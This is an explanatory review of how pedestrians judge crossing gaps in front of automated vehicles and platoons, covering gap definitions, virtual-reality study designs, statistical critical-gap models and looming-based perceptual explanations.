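# How pedestrians judge gaps in front of automated and platooning vehicles: models, virtual-reality studies and their limits

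## Gaps, crossing times and the vehicles in question

Gap acceptance is a pedestrian's decision, at a road without signals, whether to cross before the next vehicle or wait for a better opening. Researchers have studied it in traffic driven by humans for about two decades, because it determines how long pedestrians wait at the kerb and how close vehicles come to hitting them. A smaller, newer body of research examines whether the decision changes when the approaching vehicle is automated, meaning that it steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driving.

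### One pedestrian, one lane, two vehicles

A pedestrian stands at the edge of a single lane as two cars approach, one behind the other. The line along which the pedestrian means to walk (the crossing line) is clear from the moment the first car's rear passes it until the second car's front reaches it. The time gap is the length of this interval in seconds. The distance gap is the distance in metres from the first car's rear bumper to the second car's front bumper. Headway is measured from front to front, so it also includes the time the first car takes to pass.

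Time to arrival is the number of seconds until the second car reaches the crossing line if it keeps its speed. It equals the time gap at the instant the first car clears the line, and *Gap acceptance study of pedestrians crossing between platooning autonomous vehicles* (Woodman, Lu and colleagues, 2019) defines the gap as the time to arrival at that instant. The time to arrival then falls while the pedestrian decides. Crossing initiation time is the delay between the first car's rear clearing the line and the pedestrian's first step. It can be negative, since some people step off before the rear has passed.

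What remains at the end is the safety margin, the seconds between the pedestrian leaving the vehicle's path and the vehicle arriving there. Part of the literature calls it post-encroachment time. For a vehicle that keeps its speed, the margin is a subtraction:

safety margin = time gap − crossing initiation time − (lane width ÷ walking speed)

A pedestrian walking at 1.2 m/s crosses a 3.5 m lane in 2.9 s. If the time gap is 4 s and they step off 0.5 s late, the margin is 4 − 0.5 − 2.9, or about 0.6 s. If they start 0.3 s early, the margin is about 1.4 s. Someone who walks at 0.8 m/s needs 4.4 s to cross and, with the same 0.5 s delay, has a margin of about −0.9 s, so the car reaches the line while they are still in the lane unless it brakes or they hurry.

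That last case is plausible. Ye, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Wait or cross?*, describe an experiment by Liu and Tung (2014) in which 32 people watched recordings of human-driven vehicles and pressed a key when they would cross. The older participants made similar choices to the younger ones but had smaller margins because they walked more slowly.

This calculation treats the whole lane as the vehicle's path, which understates the margin. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of the lane leaves free space on both sides, so a pedestrian walking at 1.2 m/s is out of its way after 2.2 s, and the margin rises from 0.6 s to 1.3 s. A published margin is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it was calculated to the edge of the lane or the side of the car.

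Seconds and metres come apart as soon as speed varies. For a time gap of 4 s and cars 4.5 m long, the figures are:

| Speed | Distance gap | Time for one car to pass | Headway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h | 5.6 m | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| 30 km/h | 33.3 m | 0.5 s | 4.5 s |
| 50 km/h | 55.6 m | 0.3 s | 4.3 s |

Time gap and headway differ little at ordinary traffic speeds, but at the walking pace of a small shuttle the headway is nearly double the gap, so mistaking one for the other leads to a large error.

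The pedestrian has the same amount of time in all three rows, but the view from the kerb differs, and people seem to respond to the view. In a study of conventional vehicles by Petzoldt (2014), as Woodman and colleagues report it, the mean accepted gap was 3.57 s (29.71 m) at 30 km/h and 2.98 s (41.33 m) at 50 km/h. On average, people accepted a gap that was shorter in time but longer in distance when the vehicle was faster. By the sum above, a gap of 2.98 s leaves almost no spare time, even for a pedestrian who starts without delay.

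The critical gap is the gap size below which a pedestrian will not attempt to begin crossing. Woodman and colleagues give this as the usual definition and note that some authors use the term critical headway instead. Researchers cannot measure it from a single crossing. A pedestrian who rejects a 3 s gap and accepts a 5 s gap has a critical gap somewhere in between, and may choose differently on another occasion. For a group, authors therefore usually mean the gap size that people accept half the time, which they estimate with a statistical model. As a rough guide, Woodman and colleagues cite video observations by Pawar and Patil (2016) of human-driven traffic averaging 62 km/h, which put the critical gap between 3.6 and 4.3 s, or 60 to 73 m.

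### What changes when no one drives

This arithmetic does not depend on who or what controls the second car, but the pedestrian may have different information and may expect the car to behave differently.

Ye and colleagues point to earlier work in which some pedestrians felt anxious and hesitated because an automated vehicle offers no eye contact, nod or wave from a driver. It is unclear how much this matters. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Tran, Parker and Tomitsch, 2024) cites evidence that pedestrians rely mostly on the vehicle's movement when they decide to cross, and an automated vehicle still provides that cue. If so, the lack of these signals should matter mainly in slow, ambiguous encounters, where a wave settles who goes first.

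Automated vehicles may also drive differently from people. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 29, who had recently ridden in robotaxis (automated taxis). The interviewees described the cars' behaviour as consistent from trip to trip and often overcautious, though passengers' impressions are weak evidence of what pedestrians perceive. Still, if automated vehicles do drive more cautiously and more alike than people do, pedestrians who meet them often could learn to count on it. Ye and colleagues mention the concern that some pedestrians may assume such a vehicle will always yield, and step out in front of it.

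A vehicle's appearance alone can change how pedestrians behave, because they can see from it what kind of vehicle is coming. Many automated vehicles carry conspicuous sensors on the roof, and some of the vehicle models used in experiments look like no ordinary car. Tran and colleagues report a study by Ackermans and colleagues in which a conspicuous appearance made people with a poor opinion of automated vehicles more willing to cross. Tran and colleagues also note that when a partly automated car has a person in the front seat, pedestrians cannot tell who is in charge.

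Most experiments contain little automation. In the study by Woodman and colleagues, the vehicles were computer graphics that held a constant speed and spacing, with no driving software to react to participants. They counted as automated because of how they looked and what participants believed about them, so such results concern beliefs about automated vehicles more than how those vehicles behave.

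### A vehicle that keeps its speed and a vehicle that yields

The calculation above assumes that the second car keeps its speed. Crossing in front of a car that brakes for the pedestrian is a different problem, and many studies mix the two.

Suppose the car is doing 30 km/h and is 33 m from the crossing line, so it would arrive in 4 s. If it now brakes steadily to stop at the line, it decelerates gently, at about 1 m/s², and takes 8 s to get there. The pedestrian then has twice the nominal 4 s gap before the car reaches the line and stops, but has to notice that it is braking. After one second of braking, the car has slowed only to about 26 km/h and is half a metre behind where it would otherwise have been, which is hard to see from the kerb. A pedestrian who steps off within that first second is therefore acting on the gap, or on a guess about what the car will do, while one who waits three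 or four seconds is responding to the yielding.

Tran and colleagues reviewed 31 headset experiments published between 2010 and 2020. In 22 of them the vehicle might yield or drive on, in five it slowed down on every trial, and in two it never yielded. When either outcome is possible, even the trials in which the car keeps its speed do not measure gap acceptance alone, because a participant who crosses may have judged the time sufficient or may have counted on the car to brake. Deb and colleagues, whom the review cites, feared that if the car always stopped, participants would come to expect it and walk straight out.

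In 29 of the 31 experiments in the same review, participants dealt with one vehicle at a time. Where several vehicles appeared, the next one sometimes entered only after the last had gone out of sight. This design can show how people respond to an approaching car, but it rarely includes the kind of gap found in a platoon, between the rear of one vehicle and the front of the next.

### Platoons

A platoon is a group of linked vehicles that travel at a common speed with controlled spacing. Platoons come in two quite different sizes.

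The main reason to platoon lorries is to save fuel. Ye and colleagues cite simulations and field trials in which lorries about 10 m apart used 10 to 15 per cent less fuel. Short spacing also keeps other traffic from cutting in.

Woodman and colleagues worked on "pods", low-speed automated shuttles for town centres and other places that pedestrians share with vehicles. A pod moving alone through a crowd meets pedestrians constantly. Grouping the pods reduces the number of encounters and leaves long free periods between groups, when crossing is easy. The pods behind can also follow the leader's path, which saves computation. If the pods run close enough together, nobody can physically walk between them.

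However, close spacing protects a platoon from people crossing through it only when the vehicles are moving fast. At 30 km/h, a 10 m gap lasts 1.2 s, less than half the time needed to cross the 3.5 m lane. If the platoon slows to 12 km/h and keeps the same spacing, the gap lasts 3 s, just about enough to walk through. At 5 km/h it lasts more than 7 s. If the controllers instead hold the time gap constant, the vehicles move closer together as they slow. Woodman and colleagues showed participants time gaps from 2 to 5 s at speeds from 1 to 16 km/h. At 1 km/h, a 2 s gap leaves only 56 cm between vehicles.

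If a pedestrian steps into the gap ahead of the third pod anyway, that pod and every vehicle behind it must brake. The pods in front must also stop if the group is to stay together, and Woodman and colleagues assume that when one stops, all must. One person can therefore hold up the whole column, causing more disruption the longer the column is. Ye and colleagues see the same problem for lorries, where repeated hard braking by heavily loaded vehicles creates hazards of its own and reduces the savings that justified the platoon.

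Operators can deter pedestrians from crossing between platooning vehicles by spacing the vehicles closely, but this leaves each vehicle less distance to stop and less room to steer. Wider spacing allows gentler braking but encourages people to cross. The practical reason for running gap-acceptance experiments on platoons is to find out which spacings encourage crossing and which deter it.

### How researchers stage a crossing

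Most of the evidence comes from simulated traffic, because putting volunteers in front of moving vehicles is dangerous. A virtual-reality headset surrounds the wearer with a computer-generated street. Some headset systems track walking, so participants can walk across the virtual road, while others track only head turns. Woodman and colleagues used the second kind, so their 28 participants stood still, watched four pods go by and answered yes or no when asked whether they would cross between them.

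A projection room, or CAVE, shows the street on large screens around the participant, who can walk in it and see their own body. Ye and colleagues note that such rooms are expensive and take up a lot of space. The cheapest method is screen video, in which people watch a clip on a monitor and press a key or fill in a questionnaire. This makes large samples possible, but participants never have to walk through the gaps they accept. Ye and colleagues combined a questionnaire with virtual-reality video and reached 603 people.

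Many experiments add an external human-machine interface (eHMI), which uses lights, text or symbols on the vehicle to show people outside what it is doing. A message such as "I am stopping" is relevant to how pedestrians respond to a yielding vehicle, but it is less useful to a pedestrian judging the gap in front of a vehicle that will not stop.

In hidden-driver studies, also called Wizard of Oz studies, a person secretly drives a real vehicle that looks driverless. Deng and He describe several with passengers, including one by Meurer and colleagues in which ten people took 33 rides with a driver they could not see. The same deception works on people at the kerb. However, Deng and He point out that a hidden driver does not faithfully reproduce the way a robotaxi drives.

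Researchers need the deception less than they once did, because driverless cars now carry the public in many cities. Waymo (2026), the largest American operator, counted 14 cities with driverless public rides in September 2026, and Las Vegas followed within the month, according to Popa (2026), in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city*. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go service has run in Wuhan and Chongqing since 2022. It had reached 30 cities by October 2026, as 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, reported from the company's quarterly results, though that count appears to include places such as London where the cars are still being tested. Apollo Go also carries paying passengers without a driver in Dubai, where Uber customers in two districts could book the cars, according to Gokulan (2026), in *No driver, no problem?*. All of these cars travel individually, while the platoons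 that Woodman and colleagues and Ye and colleagues showed to their participants existed only in software.

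## Statistical models: estimating which gaps people accept

The methods for estimating a critical gap predate driverless taxis and come from traffic with human drivers. Engineers devised several of them for cars waiting to join a main road, not for pedestrians.

All of these models have to deal with the fact that a pedestrian's critical gap can be observed only as an interval, between the largest gap rejected and the gap accepted. Someone who arrives at the kerb and walks straight into a 9 s gap reveals only that 9 s was enough. The intervals are fairly narrow on a busy street, because many medium-sized gaps come by. They are wide on a quiet street, so the estimate depends more on the analyst's assumptions about where critical gaps fall within them.

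### Raff's method and maximum likelihood

*Comparison of Procedures to Estimate Critical Headways at Roundabouts* (Vasconcelos, Seco and Silva, 2013) applied the main methods to the same videos of drivers entering six Portuguese roundabouts. The steps in these methods are the same for pedestrians.

Raff's method is graphical. The analyst notes the gap that each person accepted and the largest gap that the same person rejected, then draws two curves against gap size. One is the share of accepted gaps shorter than a given size, which rises. The other is the share of rejected gaps longer than that size, which falls. The critical gap is the size at which they cross. With invented figures:

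| Gap size | Accepted gaps shorter than this | Largest rejected gaps longer than this |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 4% | 46% |
| 4 s | 18% | 22% |
| 5 s | 45% | 6% |

Straight lines drawn between the last two rows cross at about 4.1 s. If every pedestrian rejected at least one gap, then as many pedestrians accepted a gap shorter than 4.1 s as rejected a longer one. Vasconcelos and colleagues kept only each driver's largest rejected gap, partly so that cautious drivers, who reject many gaps, would not dominate the curve. They also cite an analysis by Wu showing that the crossing point estimates the median critical gap, not the mean.

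Maximum likelihood begins with an assumption about how critical gaps vary from person to person, usually that they follow a log-normal distribution (their logarithms form a bell curve). For each person, the analyst calculates the probability that a critical gap drawn from this distribution lies between the largest rejected gap and the accepted one:

probability for one person = F(accepted gap) − F(largest rejected gap)

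Here F is the share of people whose critical gap is below a given size. The analyst multiplies these probabilities over everyone in the sample and finds the distribution that makes the product largest.

If the median critical gap is 4 s and the standard deviation of its logarithm is 0.25, 81 per cent of people have a critical gap below 5 s and 12 per cent have one below 3 s. A pedestrian who rejected 3 s and accepted 5 s therefore contributes a probability of about 0.69. If the median were 6 s, the contribution would be only 0.23. One person's choices provide little information about the distribution, but multiplying the probabilities for several hundred people restricts the estimate to a narrow range. Researchers conventionally report the mean of the fitted distribution, which for a median of 4 s is 4.13 s, slightly higher because of the long upper tail.

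This calculation does not work for anyone who accepts a smaller gap than one they have already rejected, so the analyst has to drop such people as inconsistent. The analyst also has to drop people who rejected no gaps. At a roundabout with very light traffic, Vasconcelos and colleagues got a considerably higher value from maximum likelihood than from the other methods. They attributed this to the exclusion of drivers who entered without rejecting a gap, which removed evidence about drivers who would take short gaps.

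Kadali and Perumal (2016), in *Critical Gap Analysis based on Pedestrian Behavior during Peak-Hour Traffic*, object that both methods were made for drivers and do not reflect pedestrians' critical gaps. One difference is that a pedestrian on a road with several lanes can start before every lane is clear and pause or hurry on the way. Researchers call this a rolling gap, and studies reviewed by Ye and colleagues found that people who cross this way accept smaller gaps. A single threshold for the whole road describes such a crossing poorly.

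### The binary logit

The binary logit drops the idea of a sharp threshold and gives the probability that a pedestrian accepts a gap under stated conditions:

P(accept) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−V))

V = b₀ + b₁ × gap + b₂ × speed + b₃ × waiting time

V is a score for how attractive the gap is. Software finds the coefficients that best fit the recorded acceptances and rejections. As an invented example, suppose the fitted values are b₀ = −7, b₁ = 2 per second of gap, b₂ = −0.03 per km/h and b₃ = 0.02 per second of waiting. For a pedestrian who has waited 10 s and faces a 4 s gap in front of a car doing 50 km/h, V is −7 + 8 − 1.5 + 0.2 = −0.3, and the probability of acceptance is 43 per cent. The probability is 9 per cent for a 3 s gap and 85 per cent for a 5 s gap.

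The probability is 50 per cent when V is zero, so the 50 per cent gap follows by rearrangement:

50 per cent gap = −(b₀ + b₂ × speed + b₃ × waiting time) ÷ b₁ = (7 + 1.5 − 0.2) ÷ 2 = 4.15 s

Logit studies usually report this value as the critical gap. With these coefficients, it would fall by 0.3 s, to 3.85 s, if the pedestrian had waited 30 s longer or if the car were 20 km/h slower. The same equation gives the gap that any other percentage of pedestrians would accept. An operator who wants almost nobody to walk through a platoon would care more about the gap that one person in twenty accepts, which is 2.7 s here.

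Published coefficients vary, but the meta-analysis *To cross or not to cross?* (Theofilatos, Ziakopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives an idea of their size by combining logit results from 14 publications on crossings between junctions. Each extra second of gap multiplied the odds of acceptance (the probability of accepting divided by the probability of rejecting) by 7.22, which corresponds to a b₁ of about 2. If half of pedestrians accept a 4 s gap, that ratio implies that 88 per cent accept 5 s and 12 per cent accept 3 s.

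Each one-unit increase in vehicle speed multiplied the odds of accepting a gap by 0.9. Some experiments, however, find that people accept shorter time gaps in front of faster vehicles, probably because of how they perceive approaching vehicles. Waiting time had no significant effect.

Machine-learning models are now an alternative to the logit. Hamdan and Sipos (2026), in *Modeling Pedestrian Priority at Unsignalized Crossings Using Machine Learning*, reviewed 45 studies, 12 of which used machine learning, and found that models built from many decision trees generally predicted better than classical statistical models. Jayaraman, Tilbury and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions*, studied pedestrians' decisions in front of simulated automated vehicles. Their support vector machine, which finds the boundary that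 best separates acceptances from rejections, predicted these decisions better than a logit. It used seven inputs, including the vehicle's distance and the pedestrian's gaze.

For a vehicle that must anticipate a pedestrian at the kerb, prediction matters most. Accuracy figures can mislead, though, because pedestrians reject most gaps. In the data of Jayaraman and colleagues, 1195 of 1703 decisions were rejections, so always predicting "reject" would be right 70 per cent of the time. One of their simpler comparison models was right 76 per cent of the time. Such models also lack a coefficient that an engineer can convert directly into seconds, which is a reason to keep using the logit to estimate which gaps people accept.

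### What people accept in human-driven traffic

Pawar and Patil (2016), in *Critical gap estimation for pedestrians at uncontrolled mid-block crossings on high-speed arterials*, estimated critical gaps of 3.6 to 4.3 s by applying four methods to the same videos, which recorded 1107 decisions at two marked crossings where drivers did not yield. Raff's and Ashworth's methods gave smaller values than the two probabilistic methods, maximum likelihood and the logit, so the choice of method alone can account for differences of several tenths of a second between studies.

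Sites differ by more than that. Islam, Monoara and colleagues (2026), in *A Multiple-Linear Regression Model for Pedestrian Gap Acceptance at Road Segments*, filmed 462 pedestrians at three places in Khulna, Bangladesh, in June 2025 and used Raff's method:

| Site | Width of carriageway | Critical gap | Mean accepted gap | Time to cross at 1.2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shibbari | 6.25 m | 4.10 s | 4.34 s | 5.2 s |
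| Sonadanga | 10.4 m | 3.90 s | 4.09 s | 8.7 s |
| Gollamari | 8.5 m | 2.87 s | 3.57 s | 7.1 s |

The last column is calculated from the widths. At every site, the critical gap is shorter than the time an ordinary walker needs to cross the whole carriageway. People either crossed lane by lane, hurried, or relied on vehicles to slow down for them. The values therefore cannot serve as critical gaps for crossing a road of that width in front of a vehicle that holds its speed.

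Islam and colleagues attribute the low value at Gollamari to heavy traffic, which makes pedestrians accept shorter gaps. That may be right, but heavy traffic also leaves fewer long gaps to accept. If hardly any gaps exceed 6 s, few pedestrians can accept one. The mean accepted gap is especially sensitive to which gaps are available, because on an empty road even a reckless pedestrian mostly crosses in long gaps. *Investigating effect of surrounding factors on human behaviour at un-controlled mid-block crosswalks* (2019) recommends a mean accepted gap of 6.2 s for designing crossings in India. This does not contradict Pawar and Patil, because a mean accepted gap is a different quantity from a critical gap and is normally larger.

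### A sufficient headway

Traffic engineers also calculate a critical headway without watching anyone cross. The *Highway Capacity Manual*, the standard American reference for such work, uses a formula that the National Academies' *Guide to Pedestrian Analysis* (2022) repeats:

critical headway = crossing length ÷ walking speed + start-up and clearance time

The manual's defaults are a walking speed of 3.5 feet per second (1.07 m/s) and 3 s for starting and getting clear. Crossing a single 3.5 m lane then requires 3.3 + 3 = 6.3 s, and crossing the Gollamari carriageway requires 11 s, nearly four times the gap that Raff's method gave there. Pawar and Patil also found their values far below the manual's. For groups, the formula adds 2 s for each row of people behind the first.

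This formula gives a headway long enough for a fairly slow walker to cross with time to spare. It does not model choice, and it leaves out vehicle speed and waiting time, so its result stays the same however impatient pedestrians become. People who accept shorter gaps may walk faster, step off as the first car passes, or tolerate a thin margin, and some of them cross without any conflict. A designer can use the formula to check whether a gap is long enough, but it is a poor predictor of whether anyone will step into a shorter one.

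The manual nevertheless uses the critical headway to forecast how long pedestrians wait. On a lane carrying 720 vehicles an hour whose drivers never yield, its delay equation gives an average wait of 6.3 s for a pedestrian who requires a headway of at least 6.3 s, and 2.5 s for one who accepts 4.3 s. The equation assumes that vehicles arrive at random. Platoons violate this assumption because several short headways come in a row, followed by a long free stretch, so the equation would not apply to them even if the critical headway did.

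### Age, company and the size of the vehicle

The usual findings about who accepts shorter gaps also come from human-driven traffic. In the studies that Ye and colleagues reviewed, older people tended to want longer gaps and people in larger groups accepted shorter ones. Pedestrians were less willing to cross in front of larger vehicles. *Pedestrian gap acceptance behavior at unsignalized mid-block crossing under mixed traffic conditions* (Piyalungka, Kanitpong and Karoonsoontawong, 2025) found that in Bangkok, vehicle type influenced accepted gap size more than any other factor measured. People accepted smaller gaps in front of motorcycles.

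These patterns have exceptions. In an experiment by Beggiato and colleagues (2017), described by Woodman and colleagues, people under 30 accepted gaps about half a second shorter than people over 45 did at vehicle speeds of 10 to 30 km/h, but the difference disappeared above 35 km/h. Vehicle size made no difference below 20 km/h, but above 25 km/h people accepted smaller gaps in front of lorries than in front of cars, which the researchers had not predicted.

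In Khulna, adults accepted larger gaps than people who appeared to be over 60. Observers judged age by eye from the video, which makes any comparison by age less reliable. Being in a group made a significant difference at only one of the three sites, and the direction of the effect varied between sites.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each model holds constant. For *Pedestrian gap acceptance for mid-block street crossing*, Yannis, Papadimitriou and Theofilatos (2010) filmed a busy street in central Athens. They report that the size of the gaps people accepted depended more on the distance to the oncoming vehicle than on its speed, and also on illegally parked cars and the presence of other pedestrians. At a fixed distance, a faster car leaves less time, so a speed coefficient means something different in a model that already contains distance than in one that contains time.

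### Cautious people stay in the sample longer

A pedestrian who rejects a gap stays at the kerb and has to decide again, so field data contain more decisions from cautious people than from bold ones. In an invented example, half of all pedestrians accept any gap above 3 s, and the other half accept only gaps above 6 s. Traffic offers gaps of 2, 4, 5 and 7 s equally often, in random order. The bold pedestrians then reject an average of 0.33 gaps before crossing, and the cautious ones reject an average of 3.

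Half of this population would accept a 4 s gap. However, each cautious pedestrian sees three times as many gaps as each bold one, so people accept only 25 per cent of the 4 s gaps in the pooled record. A logit fitted to those rows would overstate how cautious the population is. Keeping only the largest rejected gap per person does not correct the bias. In this example, it gives an apparent acceptance of 67 per cent at 4 s and 40 per cent at 5 s, although the true figure is 50 per cent at both.

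The same process distorts the estimated effect of waiting. Among people facing their first gap, half would accept 4 s. Most of those people then cross, so only 25 per cent of those who face a second gap would accept 4 s. By the third gap the figure is 10 per cent. Nobody in the example changes which gaps they would accept, but the falling percentages make it look as if waiting makes people more careful.

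Real pedestrians may also grow impatient as they wait, which would have the opposite effect. *Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous Traffic* reports that some studies find longer waits lead to riskier crossings, while others find that people who wait are more cautious. The null result for waiting time in the meta-analysis by Theofilatos and colleagues could therefore hide two opposing effects, so it is weak evidence that waiting does not matter.

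The accepted gap always comes last in a pedestrian's record, after the longest wait and the most attempts. A model that compares each pedestrian only with themselves will therefore tend to show that waiting increases acceptance, even if it doesn't. The meta-analysis reports that each further attempt to cross multiplies the odds of acceptance by 16.6, an effect so large that some of it probably comes from this ordering.

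Analysing only each pedestrian's first decision avoids most of these problems but discards much of the data. A remedy that keeps more of the data is a logit that gives each pedestrian their own starting level of caution, drawn from a distribution that the model estimates along with the other coefficients. Experiments can remove the selection by design. Woodman and colleagues, for example, asked every participant about every combination of speed and gap, so bold participants did not leave the sample early.

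Even then, repeated choices remain a problem because decisions by the same person resemble one another. The 1703 decisions that Jayaraman and colleagues analysed came from 30 people, about 57 each. If two decisions by the same person have a modest correlation of 0.1, the sample provides about as much information as 260 independent decisions for estimating the effect of something like age, which does not vary within a person. An analysis that treats all 1703 as independent would give standard errors about 2.6 times too small. Similarly, holding back a fifth of the decisions to test a model shows how well it predicts new people only if all of each person's decisions fall on the same side of the split.

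### Adding a term for automation

To ask whether automation matters, an analyst can add one more term to the logit:

V = b₀ + b₁ × gap + b₂ × speed + b₃ × waiting time + d × automated

The variable "automated" is 1 for an automated vehicle and 0 for a human-driven one. Its coefficient, d, shifts the 50 per cent gap by −d ÷ b₁. With the invented coefficients above and d = 0.5, the 50 per cent gap falls from 4.15 to 3.9 s, and acceptance of a 4 s gap rises from 43 to 55 per cent. This form assumes that automation changes the score by the same amount in every situation. If people also weigh gap length or waiting differently in front of an automated vehicle, the model needs terms that multiply "automated" by those variables.

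The estimate of d includes the effect of every difference between the two groups of vehicles that the model leaves out. Jayaraman and colleagues found that the time gaps their participants accepted were similar to published figures from real streets with human drivers. If someone pooled the two data sets, the variable would be 1 for people in a headset walking on a treadmill, aged 22 on average, with a bonus that depended on crossing quickly and safely. It would be 0 for ordinary pedestrians outdoors. In two of the three driving styles, the simulated vehicles also slowed down when a participant stood waiting at the crossing. A d of zero could mean that automation has no effect, or that several of these differences cancel out.

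For d to measure only the effect of believing that no one is driving, similar people would have to face the same gaps at the same speeds, in the same setting and in front of vehicles of the same size and shape. The vehicles would also have to be equally likely to yield, and participants would have to know this. The experimenter would vary only what participants are told about the driver, preferably at random.

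Estimating how pedestrians respond to robotaxis as they actually drive requires a different comparison, because a model that holds speed and yielding constant would remove the effect of cautious driving.

When people choose more erratically, perhaps because a headset makes distances harder to judge, all the coefficients of a logit shrink towards zero by the same factor. A smaller d in a headset study than in a street study may therefore reflect only more erratic choices. The shift in seconds, −d ÷ b₁, is safer to compare across studies because the shrinkage cancels out in the ratio.

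The estimated shift should be reported with its uncertainty. If d is zero with a standard error of 0.4 and b₁ is 2, the data are compatible with a shift of about 0.4 s in either direction. That is most of the 0.6 s margin left to a pedestrian who walks at 1.2 m/s and starts half a second late into a 4 s gap.

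## Perceptual and cognitive models: how people judge an approaching vehicle

A logit model can show that vehicle speed affects which gaps people accept, but not why. Models of perception and decision-making are meant to explain this. Most start from the finding, made with ordinary cars, that people accept shorter time gaps in front of faster vehicles. This makes crossing in front of faster vehicles more dangerous, because the pedestrian needs just as long to cross and a faster car does more harm if it hits them.

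### The speed effect

In *On the relationship between pedestrian gap acceptance and time to arrival estimates*, Petzoldt (2014) tested whether people misjudge when a car will arrive. In the first of two experiments, 53 students watched three-second clips of a simulated car approaching at 30 or 50 km/h before the screen went blank. In one task they pressed a key to show whether they would have crossed, and in the other they pressed a key when they thought the car would have reached a line on the road.

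This experiment produced the mean accepted gaps given earlier, 3.57 s at the lower speed and 2.98 s at the higher. The students also judged the same arrival time to be longer when the car was faster. When Petzoldt replaced the actual gaps with each person's own estimates, the mean accepted gaps were 3.80 s and 3.70 s, so the speed effect almost disappeared. On this account, people apply the same time standard at both speeds but misjudge when the car will arrive.

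That result is less secure than it looks, because the estimates varied much more than the choices did. Petzoldt's test implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.4 to 0.6 s for the remaining difference, which just includes the original difference of 0.59 s.

The second experiment used film of a real car and two age groups. At 30 km/h, people aged 65 to 80 wanted gaps about 1.6 s longer than people aged 20 to 45 did. At 50 km/h, where extra caution would have been more useful, the two groups accepted practically the same gaps. Using people's own time estimates cut the speed effect to less than a sixth but did not remove it. Participants in both experiments sat in front of a screen, and Petzoldt warns against relying on the absolute size of the gaps.

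The speed effect holds at equal arrival times, but at equal distances people are less likely to cross in front of a faster car, which leaves them less time. Moore (1953), cited by Petzoldt, observed that about 75 per cent of pedestrians crossed in front of a vehicle 60 feet (18 m) away when it was travelling at 5 to 10 mph, but only 25 per cent did at 20 to 25 mph.

This may explain part of the conflict with the meta-analysis by Theofilatos and colleagues, in which higher speed lowered the odds of accepting a gap. Ye and colleagues list Petzoldt's study among those in which higher speed made people less willing to cross, but that is true of Petzoldt's data only when distance is equal.

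### Looming

Another explanation does not require people to estimate time at all. As a car approaches, its image on the eye grows, slowly at first and then very fast. Psychologists call this growth looming. They measure it as the rate at which the angle between the car's two sides widens. For a car of width w that heads straight for the observer at speed v from distance Z:

looming rate = w × v ÷ (Z² + w²/4)

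A car 3 s away is at 25 m if it is travelling at 30 km/h and at 50 m if it is travelling at 60 km/h. If the car is 1.8 m wide, its looming rate, the rate at which its image grows in the pedestrian's view, is about 0.024 radians per second in the first case and 0.012 in the second. Both cars leave the same time to cross, but the faster one looks less urgent because its image grows half as quickly. At equal distance, the faster car looms more quickly, at 0.048 radians per second when it is 25 m away.

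At these distances w²/4 is negligible, and the looming rate is close to w ÷ (v × T²), where T is the time to arrival. If people crossed whenever looming was below a fixed level, the time gap they accept would be inversely proportional to the square root of speed. Given Petzoldt's 3.57 s at 30 km/h, this rule predicts 2.8 s at 50 km/h. Judging by time alone would keep the gap at 3.57 s, and judging by distance alone would reduce it to 2.1 s. The observed 2.98 s is closest to the looming prediction.

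Tian, Markkula and colleagues (2022) tested whether looming explains crossing decisions in *Explaining unsafe pedestrian road crossing behaviours using a Psychophysics-based gap acceptance model*, using data from a projection room. Sixty people aged 19 to 34 stood beside a virtual lane 3.5 m wide and either walked across between two cars or stayed where they were. In each trial, both cars held the same constant speed, and each participant faced every combination of speed and gap six times.

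| Time gap | Crossed, 25 mph | Crossed, 30 mph | Crossed, 35 mph | Mean safety margin, 25 mph | Mean safety margin, 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 4.2% | 6.2% | 4.5% | −0.94 s | −1.09 s |
| 3 s | 23.6% | 26.1% | 27.7% | −0.34 s | −0.39 s |
| 4 s | 44.7% | 48.3% | 58.8% | 0.38 s | 0.29 s |
| 5 s | 69.4% | 75.4% | 82.9% | 1.21 s | 1.10 s |

Participants walked faster through short gaps, but no faster in front of faster cars, so their margins shrank as the cars' speed increased. Tian and colleagues measured these margins to the far kerb. When measured to the side of the car instead, the average margin was slightly positive in a 3 s gap, at 0.3 to 0.4 s, but still negative in a 2 s gap.

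Distance alone cannot explain participants' crossing decisions. A 3 s gap at 35 mph and a 4 s gap at 25 mph both put the second car about 45 m away, yet 28 per cent of participants crossed in the 3 s gap and 45 per cent in the 4 s gap.

Tian and colleagues then fitted a logit model in which one variable, the logarithm of the looming rate when the gap opened, replaced both time gap and speed. Their formula for the looming rate allows for the pedestrian standing to one side of the lane and seeing part of the car's flank. In a simpler regression on the pooled percentages, looming accounted for 98 per cent of the variation between conditions in the log-odds of crossing. In that regression, the probability of crossing is 50 per cent at a looming rate of about 0.011 radians per second, which corresponds to a gap of about 4.4 s at 25 mph and 3.6 s at 35 mph.

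Fitting the same regression to data that Lobjois and Cavallo (2007) collected at 40 and 60 km/h gave almost the same coefficients, which supports the idea better than a close fit to one experiment would.

The full looming model also had a better score than a conventional logit on the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters (2119 against 2146, where lower is better). Some of this advantage may come from using a logarithm. The logarithm of looming is very nearly a weighted sum of the logarithms of speed and time gap, whereas the conventional model used untransformed speed and time gap. A logit using the logarithms of both would have been a fairer comparison.

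The fitted curve also gives extreme predictions outside the range of 40 to 60 km/h. For a car moving at 5 km/h, it predicts that about 1 per cent of people would accept a 4 s gap, because a vehicle less than 6 m away looms strongly even at walking pace. Applying the curve to slow shuttles would require data from those speeds.

A wider vehicle looms more at the same speed and distance, so if pedestrians judge by looming, they should accept shorter gaps in front of narrower vehicles. Pedestrians in Bangkok accepted shorter gaps in front of motorcycles, which fits this prediction. The experiment by Beggiato and colleagues contradicts it, because above 25 km/h people accepted smaller gaps in front of lorries than in front of cars. Tian and colleagues also cite this experiment against Petzoldt's explanation, because speed affected people's time estimates differently from their crossing choices.

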